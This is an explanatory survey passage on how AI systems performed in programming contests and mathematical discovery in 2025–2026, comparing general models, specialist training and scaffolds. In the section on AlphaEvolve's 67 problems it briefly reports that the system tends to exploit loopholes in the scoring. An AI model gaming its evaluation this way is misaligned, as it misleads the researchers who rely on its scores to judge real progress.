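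The World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) followed in September. University teams of three had five hours to solve 12 problems, with no partial credit. OpenAI's models solved all 12, while the best human team solved 11. GPT-5, then OpenAI's main public model, produced 11 of the solutions, each correct on the first submission. An unreleased reasoning model solved the hardest problem on its ninth submission. OpenAI said it had built no special harness, but Willison notes that the models could run code. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that the unreleased model also chose which of GPT-5's answers to submit.

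An advanced version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 of the 12 problems, which Google DeepMind (2025) said would have placed it second among the university teams. SQ Magazine (2025) describes a scaffold in which several Gemini agents worked in parallel, ran their code and refined their answers.

Both ICPC entries therefore had more help than a chatbot has in a single conversation. GPT-5 did less well in *LiveOIBench*, which tested 34 models on recent informatics olympiads. It ranked first among the models and beat most human contestants on average, but fell short of the top medallists.

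### The contests of 2026

OpenAI won both divisions of the AtCoder finals in July 2026. For the heuristic final, the organisers chose a task they expected to favour people, but Dębiak guessed that the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match OpenAI's score. In the seven-hour algorithm final, OpenAI's system solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. It scored 8,300 points, and the best human scored 4,300.

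The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC champion who works at OpenAI, described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release, with a small harness for using more computing on each problem. The system had no internet access. It needed about three hours and several failed attempts to solve the fourth problem. Minaiev said that OpenAI could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

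A larger scaffold had already done well at similar tasks. Sakana AI reports in *First AI Agent to Win a Competitive Optimization Programming Contest* that its agent won one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests against 804 people, using general models from several companies and about $1,300 of computing.

The best-documented AI entry at the 2026 IOI was a specialist. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia trained its general model Nemotron-3-Ultra on contest problems and ran it during the olympiad in August. It scored 535.4 points, above the gold threshold of 361.12. The human winner, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27 in a field of nearly 400 (People's Daily Online, *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad*, 2026). Nvidia's run was unofficial and the organisers did not supervise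 it. The team followed the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions, but used up to 760 graphics chips.

General models have since reached the top of an IOI benchmark too. On 19 November 2026, Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 100%, costing $5.31 and $6.50 per test respectively. A benchmark is weaker evidence than a live contest, because its problems may have been in the models' training data. The next ICPC World Finals, which could provide live evidence, were planned for November 2026 but are now scheduled for 4–9 April 2027.

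| Contest | AI entry | Training for contests | Support around the model | Place among human entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2025 | OpenAI model | Specially adapted, by one account | Not published | 2nd |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI general models | None for this contest | Ensemble | 6th |
| ICPC 2025 | GPT-5 and an unreleased model | None for this contest | Code execution, a model that chose answers | 1st |
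| ICPC 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Not published | Parallel agents | 2nd |
| AtCoder algorithm final, 2026 | Model comparable to GPT-5.6 | Not published | Small harness | 1st |
| IOI 2026 | Nvidia's contest-trained model | Extensive | Repeated sampling and selection | Above the winner |

### What training and selection added to Nvidia's model

Nvidia's experiments separate the model's contribution from those of the training and the scaffold. The team collected 22,000 contest problems and trained two of its models on worked solutions written by a stronger general model. It also gave the smaller model some reinforcement learning.

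The scaffold, GenCorrect, works in five rounds. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and GenCorrect submits ten that differ as much as possible. It then shows the model some of the earlier programs and their scores on each subtask. The official judge serves as the verifier, as it does for human contestants.

On the problems of the 2025 IOI, where gold required 438.3 points, the scores were:

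| Stage | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one attempt | 130 | 273 |
| After training on worked solutions, one attempt | 280 | 304 |
| After reinforcement learning, one attempt | 291 | Not done |
| With five rounds of GenCorrect | 468 | 502 |

The specialised contest training more than doubled the smaller model's score but added only about 31 points to the larger one, which was already fairly strong. GenCorrect, a simple loop with feedback from the judge, added nearly 200 points to the larger model.

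For the live contest, the team switched to worked solutions from GLM-5.2, another general model. This raised the larger model's single-attempt score to 59.4% of the available points, still below the 66.0% that GLM-5.2 scored without training from Nvidia. Because more attempts helped more than better ones, the team then compressed its model to run 3.7 times as fast, although this cut the score to 52.8%. It also expanded the last round to 1,000 programs per problem and ranked them with generated tests, much as o1-ioi had done.

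That last change may not have mattered much. In five later runs with the standard version of GenCorrect, the system scored between 495.0 and 545.8 points on the 2026 problems, with an average of 521.72. The live score of 535.4 falls within this range.

### How far the record favours the generalist view

Specialist systems reached each early milestone in competitive programming, but general models quickly overtook them. AlphaCode performed close to the median entrant in 2022, and by 2026 a general model with a small harness was beating the strongest finalists. The model that solved 11 of the ICPC problems in 2025 had the same weights as a public chatbot. Neither AlphaCode nor the unreleased models that won gold at the mathematical olympiad that summer shared their weights with a public product.

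OpenAI's central comparison is limited, however, because o3 had both much more training than o1-ioi and a simpler selection method. A stronger model with simple selection can evidently beat a weaker one with an elaborate strategy, but o3 might have scored higher still with o1-ioi's strategy, and El-Kishky and colleagues don't report that combination. Nvidia's results suggest that selection and feedback can remain valuable even for strong models. They also suggest that a scaffold can substitute for a better model, since a model that averaged well below gold on single attempts outscored the best human contestant when it used GenCorrect.

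As with the mathematical olympiad, the larger difficulty is that a general model may owe its result mostly to practice in that one field. OpenAI did not build o3 for contests, but it hasn't published how much of o3's training involved code. If practice explains most of the rating, AI's climb from the median to the top shows how fast companies can improve a skill they train for directly, and other skills could lag far behind.

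El-Kishky and colleagues offer some evidence that the improvement was broader. They tested the models on SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to repair 500 real faults in existing software. Without any strategy built for the test, o3 scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1. They also used 65 larger programming projects from the company HackerRank, without giving the models public tests to check their work against. On the first attempt, o1-preview completed about 10 percentage points more of these than GPT-4o, and o1 improved on that by another three. These tasks are closer to a programmer's job than a contest is, but they are still programming, and tests still decide whether an answer is correct. The models may therefore have improved mainly where their developers could reward them automatically.

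## Whether general models absorb the specialized scaffolds

For the 2024 informatics olympiad, OpenAI's engineers built a scaffold that tested o1-ioi's programs. The company's later model o3 wrote similar tests without one. If general models often take over a scaffold's work in this way, a hybrid's success is an early sign of what they will soon do alone. But people who say this has happened may mean any of three things:

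- The scaffold became unnecessary: the model does just as well with none.
- The scaffold became simpler: a short loop does as well as an elaborate one around the same model.
- The scaffold's abilities moved into the weights: training taught the model to do what the scaffold used to do.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. For example, a stronger model might find a proof directly, without the search that the scaffold carried out. The scaffold would then be unnecessary, even though the model had learned nothing from it.

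### How a network learns from a search

A search can find a good answer to one problem, but by itself it does nothing to make the next problem easier. Expert iteration fixes this by training a network on the search's results. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed it for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Each round has four steps:

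1. The network plays against itself to produce a varied set of positions.
2. A slow tree search looks for the best move in each position.
3. Training makes the network's choices more like the search's.
4. The search uses the improved network to decide which moves to explore, so it is stronger in the next round.

AlphaZero's training loop works in much the same way, as *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out.

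Anthony and colleagues first trained a network to imitate a search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. Without any search of its own, the network then won 87 of 162 games against the one it had imitated. But when they put the network inside the search, the combination won 97% of its games against the original search. The original with twice as many simulations would have won only 56%. A network can therefore absorb one search almost completely and still gain a lot from another.

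For a language model, the search can be as simple as trying many times and letting a verifier pick out the successes. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on 5% of its tries. The chance that at least one of 64 independent tries succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{64}\approx 0.96$$

so the verifier finds a correct solution to about 96 of every 100 such problems. Developers train the model on these solutions, and suppose its success rate on a single try rises to 20%. It now needs only 15 tries for the same 96% chance.

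Training also helps the model solve harder problems. A model with a 0.1% success rate on a problem has only a 6% chance of solving it in 64 tries. If training raises the rate to 1%, that chance rises to 47%, which gives the model more solutions to learn from in the next round.

Real models gain less than this from extra tries, because they tend to repeat their mistakes. The method also teaches them nothing about problems they never solve.

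### How reasoning takes over from search

In a tree search, ordinary code tracks the branches and decides when to abandon one. A reasoning model can do some of this within a single long text, by noting that an approach has led to a contradiction, returning to an earlier step and trying something else.

A model can learn when to check its work or change its approach through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be verified. If attempts that include these steps succeed more often, training makes the steps more common. The amount of text the model can handle still limits how much it can explore.

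*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) reports some measurements of this process in ByteDance's Lean prover, which was trained with a reward of 1 when Lean accepted its complete proof and −1 otherwise. During training, its success rate on practice problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while its average number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10 and its average text shrank from about 28,000 tokens to 17,000. It also looked up fewer theorems in Lean's library, apparently because it had learned the ones it needed.

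The previous version, described in *Seed-Prover* (2025), solved 201 Putnam problems with a light procedure of retries and summaries, and 331 with a heavier workflow. The new model solved 359 of 660 with a light procedure alone. This is fairly good evidence that abilities moved into the model's weights, but the new model also had a lot of extra training, and some of its gain may be unrelated to the old workflow.

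ByteDance then built another workflow around the new model. One model writes a proof in ordinary language, another splits it into smaller claims, and the trained prover tries to prove each claim in Lean. This raised the share of Putnam problems solved to 88%, a record at the time. As in Hex, a new search helped even after training had made the old one redundant.

### General models in an elaborate scaffold

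By mid-2026, developers could get similar results from general models they had not trained for Lean. *LEAP* (Kung, Song et al., 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro inside a scaffold that splits a theorem into smaller claims, called lemmas. The scaffold records how the lemmas depend on one another, reuses any it has already proved, and asks a language model whether each proposed split makes the problem easier.

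They tested it on 60 olympiad-style problems, half of them basic and half advanced:

| System | Attempts per problem | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, a model trained for Lean | 128 | 10.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro without feedback | 128 | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| Aristotle | 2 | 76.7% | 20.0% |
| LEAP without shared lemmas | Not stated | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| LEAP | 2 | 83.3% | 56.7% |

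In another test, each model made a single attempt at the basic problems and could revise it up to 20 times using Lean's error messages. Gemini solved 36.6%, more than it had with 128 separate attempts. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 6.6%. Gemini's ability to interpret error messages and repair proofs seems to come from its broader training, which supports the generalist view.

LEAP shows that a general model can do without specialised training for Lean, but the model still relied on a scaffold. On the 2025 Putnam problems, Gemini solved none with 128 unaided attempts per problem, while LEAP solved all 12. When Kung and colleagues removed the model that reviews proposed splits, LEAP failed all eight attempts at problem A5, one of the hardest.

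However, a simpler scaffold might have worked just as well. The same Gemini model later solved all 12 problems, including A5, in a loop without a reviewer or a plan for splitting theorems. LEAP may need its reviewer because of how it divides problems.

### General models in a simple loop

*OEIS OPEN* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested language models in simple loops on the 492 conjectures about number sequences that AlphaProof Nexus had attempted. Each model had a budget of at most $50 per conjecture and could run commands, edit files and check how much money remained. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 conjectures, compared with 44 for AlphaProof Nexus. Both averaged about $10 per success.

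The comparison exaggerates the advantage of the simple loop. Claude Opus 4.8 came out about three months after the Gemini model inside AlphaProof Nexus, so the newer model may account for much of the difference. People had also checked that the 44 solved conjectures were correctly translated into Lean, while Adamczewski did not check those translations for the 147.

In a more useful comparison within the study, Adamczewski gave the same models a more complex scaffold, with helper agents, a lasting memory and a to-do list, and tested them on a random sample of 100 conjectures. Neither this scaffold nor access to 476,000 mathematics papers made a difference. These results support the claim that scaffolds can be simpler, although neither addition was designed specifically for proving theorems.

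In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) compared a simple loop with elaborate ones that used the same models. In their system, also called h1, the model edits a Lean file and sees any errors after each edit. If the final check rejects its proof, the model summarises what it has learned and continues. The model gets no instructions to plan the proof or divide it into lemmas.

One comparison was with *Goedel-Architect* (2026), which draws up a network of lemmas, tries to prove each one and revises the network when it gets stuck. The others were with AlphaProof Nexus and MerLean, another system with a prescribed workflow.

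| Problems | Model | Elaborate scaffold | h1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 672 Putnam problems | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Goedel-Architect: 597 solved in up to four runs, $1.47 per problem | 598 solved in one run, $1.08 per problem |
| Five Erdős problems | Gemini 3.1 Pro | AlphaProof Nexus: 76% success rate, $317 per success | 82.5% success rate, $121 per success |
| Erdős problem 125 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | AlphaProof Nexus: solved | No success in 16 attempts |
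| 23 theorems at the level of doctoral exams | Claude Opus 4.7 | MerLean: 10 solved, $118 per success | 9 solved, $44 per success |

Goedel-Architect also had proofs in ordinary language to guide it, which makes h1's result more impressive. The comparison on five Erdős problems is less conclusive because its average covers only problems that both systems solved at least once. This excludes Problem 125, where the elaborate system did better.

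Moalla and colleagues also tested h1 on 100 research conjectures with known solutions. AlphaProof had solved 50 of them. h1 matched that number using DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive general model, with a spending limit of less than $0.30 per problem. The model's training data may have included some of the solutions, and outsiders can't tell how many. But with GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 also settled eight of 236 problems listed as open, so memorization is unlikely to explain all of h1's success.

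The cost of good results has fallen quickly. *Eureka* reports solving nearly all the Putnam problems at an average cost of $0.17 per problem, including failed attempts. Mistral AI estimates that Seed-Prover 1.5, which scored lower less than a year earlier, cost $300 per problem. Eureka's developers did not train its DeepSeek model for the task, but DeepSeek may have trained the model on a lot of Lean. Domain training may therefore still be needed, but as part of building general models.

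### What a simple scaffold still has to do

The design of a loop can matter a great deal even when the loop is simple. Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with AxProverBase, which makes the model rewrite the whole proof after each round of feedback. With Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of $20 per problem, h1 solved 69 of 100 Putnam problems and AxProverBase solved 18. About 42% of AxProverBase's failed checks came from loading part of Lean's library incorrectly. This can't happen in h1, which loads the whole library in advance.

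When Moalla and colleagues removed h1's tools for searching the library and testing fragments of a proof, its score fell from 69 to 49. Restoring any one of these tools recovered most of the loss.

Making the model keep trying also helped. On 100 algebra problems at or above the level of doctoral exams, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. With h1's instructions and Lean tools, it solved 73, and in h1 itself it solved 83. Claude Code lets the model stop before it has a valid proof, while h1 makes it continue until the budget runs out.

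Restarts were similarly useful in Eureka. It solved 86% of the Putnam problems in its first run and nearly all of them after starting new conversations from its saved work. On 24 recent olympiad and Putnam problems, restarts raised the number solved from 5 to 22.

These studies therefore don't support the claim that scaffolds are unnecessary for Lean proofs. Scaffolds mostly no longer prescribe how to prove a theorem, but they still determine how easily the model can check its work and how long it keeps working on a proof.

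The evidence that general models absorb specialized scaffolds is stronger for olympiad proofs in ordinary language. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* describes a workflow of repeated checking and revision that solved five of the six 2025 problems with public models. The same models did much worse without it. A year later, Claude Opus 5 solved all six new problems without tools or a scaffold.

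The same paper gives a research example where structure may still have helped. Its Rethlas agent, built on GPT-5.4, has instructions to construct examples, look for counterexamples and search a large collection of theorems. The agent proved a result about algebraic groups for which the newer GPT-5.5 Pro produced an entirely wrong proof. This is only one problem, though, and GPT-5.5 Pro might have succeeded with more attempts.

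### The bitter lesson

Moalla and colleagues present their results as an example of the bitter lesson, Sutton's argument that more computing outperforms built-in human knowledge in the long run. A workflow that requires a model to plan, divide and review a proof reflects people's ideas about how to do mathematics. Those ideas may help a weak model but restrict a strong one. A loop that only supplies feedback and time should benefit from each new model without a redesign.

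h1 solved 9 theorems with Claude Opus 4.7, and the same loop solved 13 with Claude Opus 4.8, compared with MerLean's 10. But MerLean would probably have improved with the newer model too, as Moalla and colleagues acknowledge, so this doesn't show that the newer model needed a workflow less.

They expect future models to learn the strategies now built into workflows. Their experiments don't test whether this has happened, because they compare finished models without examining how training changed them. The results would look the same if newer models were simply better at mathematics.

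The bitter lesson is also consistent with the continued use of search. A long run of h1 is a search, and one successful attempt went through 1,123 rounds of reflection. The model now makes most of the decisions about what to try next, rather than the code around it. People designed h1's tools, but Moalla and colleagues suggest that a future model might build better ones for each problem.

### Training a model on one problem

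A model can also become more specialised by absorbing a search. AlphaEvolve leaves its model unchanged, but some later systems train the model during the search, much as AlphaProof trained on variants of a hard problem.

*ThetaEvolve* describes a loop like AlphaEvolve's with reinforcement learning added. On the problem of packing 26 circles to maximize the sum of their radii, a model with 1.5 billion weights averaged 2.35 with this training. Without it, the model reached only 2.10, even after generating three times as many programs.

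The researchers then stopped the training and ran the loop again with the trained weights. The loop improved its programs faster than it had with the original weights and finished with a better result. Since nothing else had changed, this is direct evidence that some of the ability had moved into the weights. But the training depended on the search. When the model had to start from the same initial program every time, it did worse than an untrained model that could build on earlier programs.

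Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, went further by designing the training to produce one excellent answer. Their system, TTT-Discover, trains OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on 25,600 attempts at a single problem, for about $500. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, *R*. For each starting solution, TTT-Discover instead raises

$$J=\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

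where 𝔼 means the average over attempts, and a larger β gives more weight to the best ones. Suppose a safe method always scores 0.5, while a risky one scores 1 in a tenth of attempts and 0 in the rest. The safe method has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.1. With β = 10, however, *J* is 5 for the safe method and about 7.7 for the risky one, so training favours the risky method. This makes sense for a discovery, which only has to succeed once.

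TTT-Discover improved on AlphaEvolve's result for a problem Erdős posed in 1955 about how evenly two sets of numbers can overlap. It lowered the bound by 0.000048, from 0.380924 to 0.380876, whereas AlphaEvolve had lowered the human record by 0.000003. TTT-Discover also wrote a program for one type of graphics chip that ran about twice as fast as the best human entry in a competition.

An ablation on another chip shows what training and search each contributed. The best human program took 1,371 microseconds.

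| Trains the weights | Builds on earlier solutions | Best time in microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1,203 |
| No | Yes | 2,061 |
| Yes | No | 5,274 |
| No | No | 5,352 |

These are the best times from single runs, but the differences are large. Training helped little without the search, and only the combination beat the human record. *CURIO* (2026) likewise describes training and search as complementary.

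Yuksekgonul and colleagues train a general model to specialize in one mathematical bound or one piece of chip software, and they don't need the trained model to be good at anything else. Its success shows what a general model can become with extra training, but the original model is no better at other work.

A single system can also combine general and specialised parts. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a method that trains only a small model, which decides what to change in a solution. A stronger model with fixed weights writes the program.

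Training on one problem may not always produce such a narrow skill. In the ThetaEvolve experiments, weights trained on circle packing also improved average results on mathematical problems the model had not trained on. The researchers suggest training on many such problems at once, which could build the skill into a general model, but they have not yet tried it.

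## Discoveries that cannot be placed on a human scale of skill

Hundreds of people attempt the same contest problems, so a system's score can be ranked among theirs. An open problem in mathematics has only a record, set by whoever got furthest, and nobody knows what a beginner or an average mathematician would have achieved in the same time. A program that beats the record has passed the best human result, but nobody can say when it passed the average one. For an unproved theorem there isn't even a range of human results, because neither novices nor experts have proved it.

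### Cap sets in eight dimensions

A cap set is a set of grid points with no three in a line. Before FunSearch, the largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points and came from a complicated combination of smaller cap sets. FunSearch found one with 512 points, about 3% more, although nobody had given it a method for combining smaller sets. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then simplified its program by hand into an explicit recipe for building the set. Mathematicians know the true maximum only up to six dimensions, where it is 112, and the eight-dimensional grid has far too many possible sets to check them all.

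Only four of its 140 runs reached 512 points, so someone would need about 24 runs for an even chance of reaching that score. A contest rating would reflect all 140 runs, while a record reflects only the best. Peran and colleagues therefore ask developers of such systems to publish the whole distribution of their results.

FunSearch was much more reliable on a related question, how fast the largest cap set grows as dimensions are added. Each extra dimension multiplies its size by a roughly constant factor, which mathematicians had shown lies between 2.2180 and 2.756. Every FunSearch run on this problem beat the lower bound. The best of the first programs raised it to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed a symmetry in that program and searched only for symmetrical solutions, which raised the bound to 2.2202. About four-fifths of the gain came after people had studied the first result. The old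 bound of 2.2180 wasn't purely human work either, since its discoverers had used a SAT solver.

### Multiplying 4 × 4 matrices

The usual way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, or square tables of numbers, takes 64 multiplications, four for each of the 16 entries in the result. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix whose entries are 2 × 2 blocks, so applying his method at both levels takes only 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

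Google DeepMind built AlphaTensor to look for better methods of multiplying matrices. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) explains that it applied AlphaZero's approach to a one-player game. The game starts with a three-dimensional table of numbers that represents the matrix multiplication. Each move subtracts a pattern that stands for one multiplication of numbers, and the player tries to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. AlphaTensor did this in 47 moves, but only in an arithmetic with just the numbers 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. For ordinary numbers, it got no lower than 49.

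AlphaTensor set another record in the same two-number arithmetic, cutting the multiplications needed for 5 × 5 matrices from 98 to 96. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer published a method that needs 95.

AlphaEvolve's method with 48 multiplications works for complex numbers, which include the ordinary ones. Novikov and colleagues call it the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in this setting in 56 years. Within weeks, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic converted it into a version that uses no complex numbers.

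The words "in this setting" are important, because a method with 48 multiplications is older than Strassen's. In 1968, the computer scientist Shmuel Winograd used the identity

$$x_1y_1+x_2y_2=(x_1+y_2)(x_2+y_1)-x_1x_2-y_1y_2$$

The right-hand side has more multiplications, but *x*₁*x*₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and *y*₁*y*₂ only on a column of the second, so each can be computed once and reused across a whole row or column of the result. For 4 × 4 matrices, this takes 32 multiplications for the entries, eight for the rows and eight for the columns, a total of 48. Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46 in 1970.

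Winograd's identity holds only if *ab* = *ba*, which is true of numbers but not of matrices. Unlike Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's methods, it therefore can't be applied to blocks, so it doesn't give the same savings on large matrices. AlphaEvolve's result is new among methods that work on blocks, but for a single pair of 4 × 4 matrices of numbers, it needs two more multiplications than a method from 1970.

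### The kissing number in 11 dimensions

In three dimensions, at most 12 equal spheres can touch a central one of the same size. Isaac Newton believed this in 1694, but the proof took more than two centuries. Nobody knows the maximum in 11 dimensions, so people compete to fit in more. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the record stood at 582 for about 40 years, until the mathematician Mikhail Ganzhinov reached 592 in 2022. AlphaEvolve reached 593 in 2025.

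Bianchi and colleagues run EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents submit solutions to open problems, read one another's work and discuss it. In spring 2026, its agents found room for a 594th sphere. One agent started from another's arrangement, in which some spheres overlapped very slightly, and reduced the overlaps almost to zero. It then found that the numbers describing the angles between spheres were nearly whole, and rounding them gave an exact solution. Agents extended the same technique to 600 spheres fairly easily. They found that all these arrangements shared 496 spheres, and by searching a wider family of arrangements they reached 604, which was still the record in September.

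AlphaEvolve beat the best human result by one sphere, and the agents beat it by 12. Nobody can convert those margins into a difference in skill, and Ganzhinov alone had added ten spheres.

In June 2026, AI held the record in 11 dimensions, but people had just improved the one in 12. *GigaEvo* (2025) describes an open-source system like AlphaEvolve that tried to beat the 12-dimensional record of 840 but only matched it. *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12* (2026) then reported an arrangement of 841, which researchers had found by combining numerical optimisation with knowledge of the geometry. They also came very close to an arrangement of 842.

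Work on kissing numbers also shows that a record doesn't identify the kind of system that set it. *Finding Kissing Numbers with Game-theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes PackingStar, a specialist trained for this problem and its generalisations, which improved 15 bounds. Qiushi Engine, a system of language-model agents that had earlier run experiments in optics, looks much more like a generalist. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that it improved the kissing number in 19 dimensions.

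### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

A larger sample gives a fairer picture than a few records. Terence Tao, Javier Gómez-Serrano and two other mathematicians tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory for *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. They report that it rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and found a better one in several, but they don't give a single tally. In the earlier, smaller set, AlphaEvolve fell short of the best known construction on roughly 5% of problems.

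Matching a published result is weaker evidence than beating one, because Gemini's training data may have included the solution. AlphaEvolve also missed some results that people had already found. In one task, based on the prime number theorem, the goal is to find the highest-scoring function under certain constraints. AlphaEvolve scored 0.921. Bianchi and colleagues put the task on their website partly because much better human solutions existed, and their agents have since reached 0.995.

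The four mathematicians caution that AlphaEvolve needs expert advice and tends to exploit loopholes in the scoring. On most of these problems, it can also only find constructions, not prove that better ones are impossible. It can show that 593 spheres fit by producing an arrangement, but showing that 900 don't fit would require a proof that covers every possible arrangement. They had no way to use AlphaEvolve for strong results of that kind.

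### Substitutes for a human scale

People usually judge how impressive a discovery is by something other than a distribution of human scores. The easiest measure to look up is how long the problem had been open, but this works badly for records because the count starts again with every improvement. In 11 dimensions, the bound of 582 spheres had stood for about 40 years when Ganzhinov beat it. The next bound, 592, had stood for about three years when AlphaEvolve beat it, and 593 had stood for about one year when the agents beat it. By this measure, the task was getting easier, although each new arrangement had to hold more spheres than the last.

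A problem's age also includes years when nobody was working on it, so the number and skill of the people who tried may be a better measure. But even a famous problem can have parts that get little attention. Newton gave the kissing problem its prestige, and Ma and colleagues describe their results as progress on a "Hilbert-calibre problem", a reference to David Hilbert's 1900 list of great problems. Yet according to *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026), the published tables traditionally stopped at dimension 48 and resumed at 64. That paper improved the bound in all 13 dimensions it covers, and Yang and colleagues improved seven of the same ones. These are real results, but few people had tried to improve these bounds until recently.

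Another possibility is to estimate the expert time that a system saved. This makes sense for Google's low-level code, because engineers had done the same job before and knew that it took months. For a record, the estimate depends on which method the expert would have chosen. One of AlphaEvolve's problems is to fit 11 regular hexagons with sides of length 1 into the smallest possible larger hexagon. Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026), in *ImprovEvolve*, give the successive results:

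| Method | Side of the larger hexagon |
|---|---|
| Best human packing | 3.9434 |
| AlphaEvolve | 3.9301 |
| General optimisation software | 3.9249 |
| ImprovEvolve | 3.9245 |

An expert might have needed months to match AlphaEvolve by inventing a new search, but might have found a better packing in far less time by writing the problem in a form suited to existing software.

The size of an improvement can overstate or understate the achievement. Sander beat ten circle-packing records by 2.4% to 5.4%, while AlphaEvolve's gain for 26 circles was about 0.07%. But Sander's starting program alone beat all ten, so those records were probably weak. FunSearch raised the growth factor for cap sets by only 0.1%, but that gain compounds with every dimension. In a thousand dimensions, the new factor corresponds to sets about 2.7 times as large.

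A success rate over a fixed list of problems avoids some of these difficulties because it includes the failures, but it still depends on how the list was chosen. EinsteinArena's agents set what Bianchi and colleagues count as new records on 11 of 15 problems, or 73%, while AlphaProof Nexus solved 2.5% of its Erdős problems. The two lists contain different kinds of problems, so this gap doesn't mean the agents are thirty times as capable. EinsteinArena's problems all have scores that can rise by tiny amounts, and the organisers included some because they left a lot of room for improvement, whereas an Erdős problem counts only if the system settles it completely.

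Lists of problems are most useful for comparing two systems. For example, a newer model in a simple loop settled 147 of 492 number-sequence conjectures, while AlphaProof Nexus had settled 44 of them. No group of mathematicians has worked through all 492 under similar conditions, so these results don't show how either system compares with people.

### The theorems of 2026

The theorems AI proved in late 2026 are much harder to dismiss as neglected problems. They are also even harder to place on a scale of human skill, because a proof is either complete or not.

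The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the prime numbers can stray from their average spacing. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in November that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

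The underlying model was therefore a version of Anthropic's general model, which counts against classing the result with AlphaGo. It is unclear how much scaffolding Claude had. Because Claude worked with a professional number theorist, the result doesn't show that it would have found the right approach alone. For the same reason, it would mean little to say that the pair surpassed the best human.

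The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns how much of its input a computer has to read. It implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer readings than an ordinary computer. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence found a proof on the third day of a run. The system used an unreleased model from Anthropic. Lean has checked the proof, and Scott Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have understood it.

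Here one company built the scaffold and another built the model, as with the many proof systems that anyone can run on a commercial model. This makes the system a hybrid like AlphaEvolve. But the unreleased model may have had an unusual amount of training in mathematics, and it is also unclear how much people steered the run.

Google DeepMind's result, from 2 December, is the best documented of the three. Every whole number splits into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. If we allow the square root of −5, for instance, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). For each such system, mathematicians measure the failure with a finite collection of elements called the class group. Some elements give zero when five copies of them are added together. Zero is always one of these elements, and the number of them is always a power of 5.

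In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that the average total is exactly 2 for systems built from square roots of negative numbers. If every total were either 1 or 5, a quarter of the systems would need a total of 5 to give that average. They predicted the same average for every odd prime in place of 5. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had proved the case of 3 in 1971, but nobody had been able to show even that the average for 5 was finite. The new proof shows that it is exactly 2. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) points out that this settles only one case of the predictions.

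新智元's *刚刚，谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) reports that an internal version of Gemini 4 produced the proof inside Cogentic, a scaffold that has independent copies of the model try several approaches to a problem. Some language-model reviewers check each draft for errors, and others compare drafts to find shared mistakes. They treat every step as wrong until it is proved. Cogentic stores the steps that pass review, even those from rejected drafts, along with the approaches that failed.

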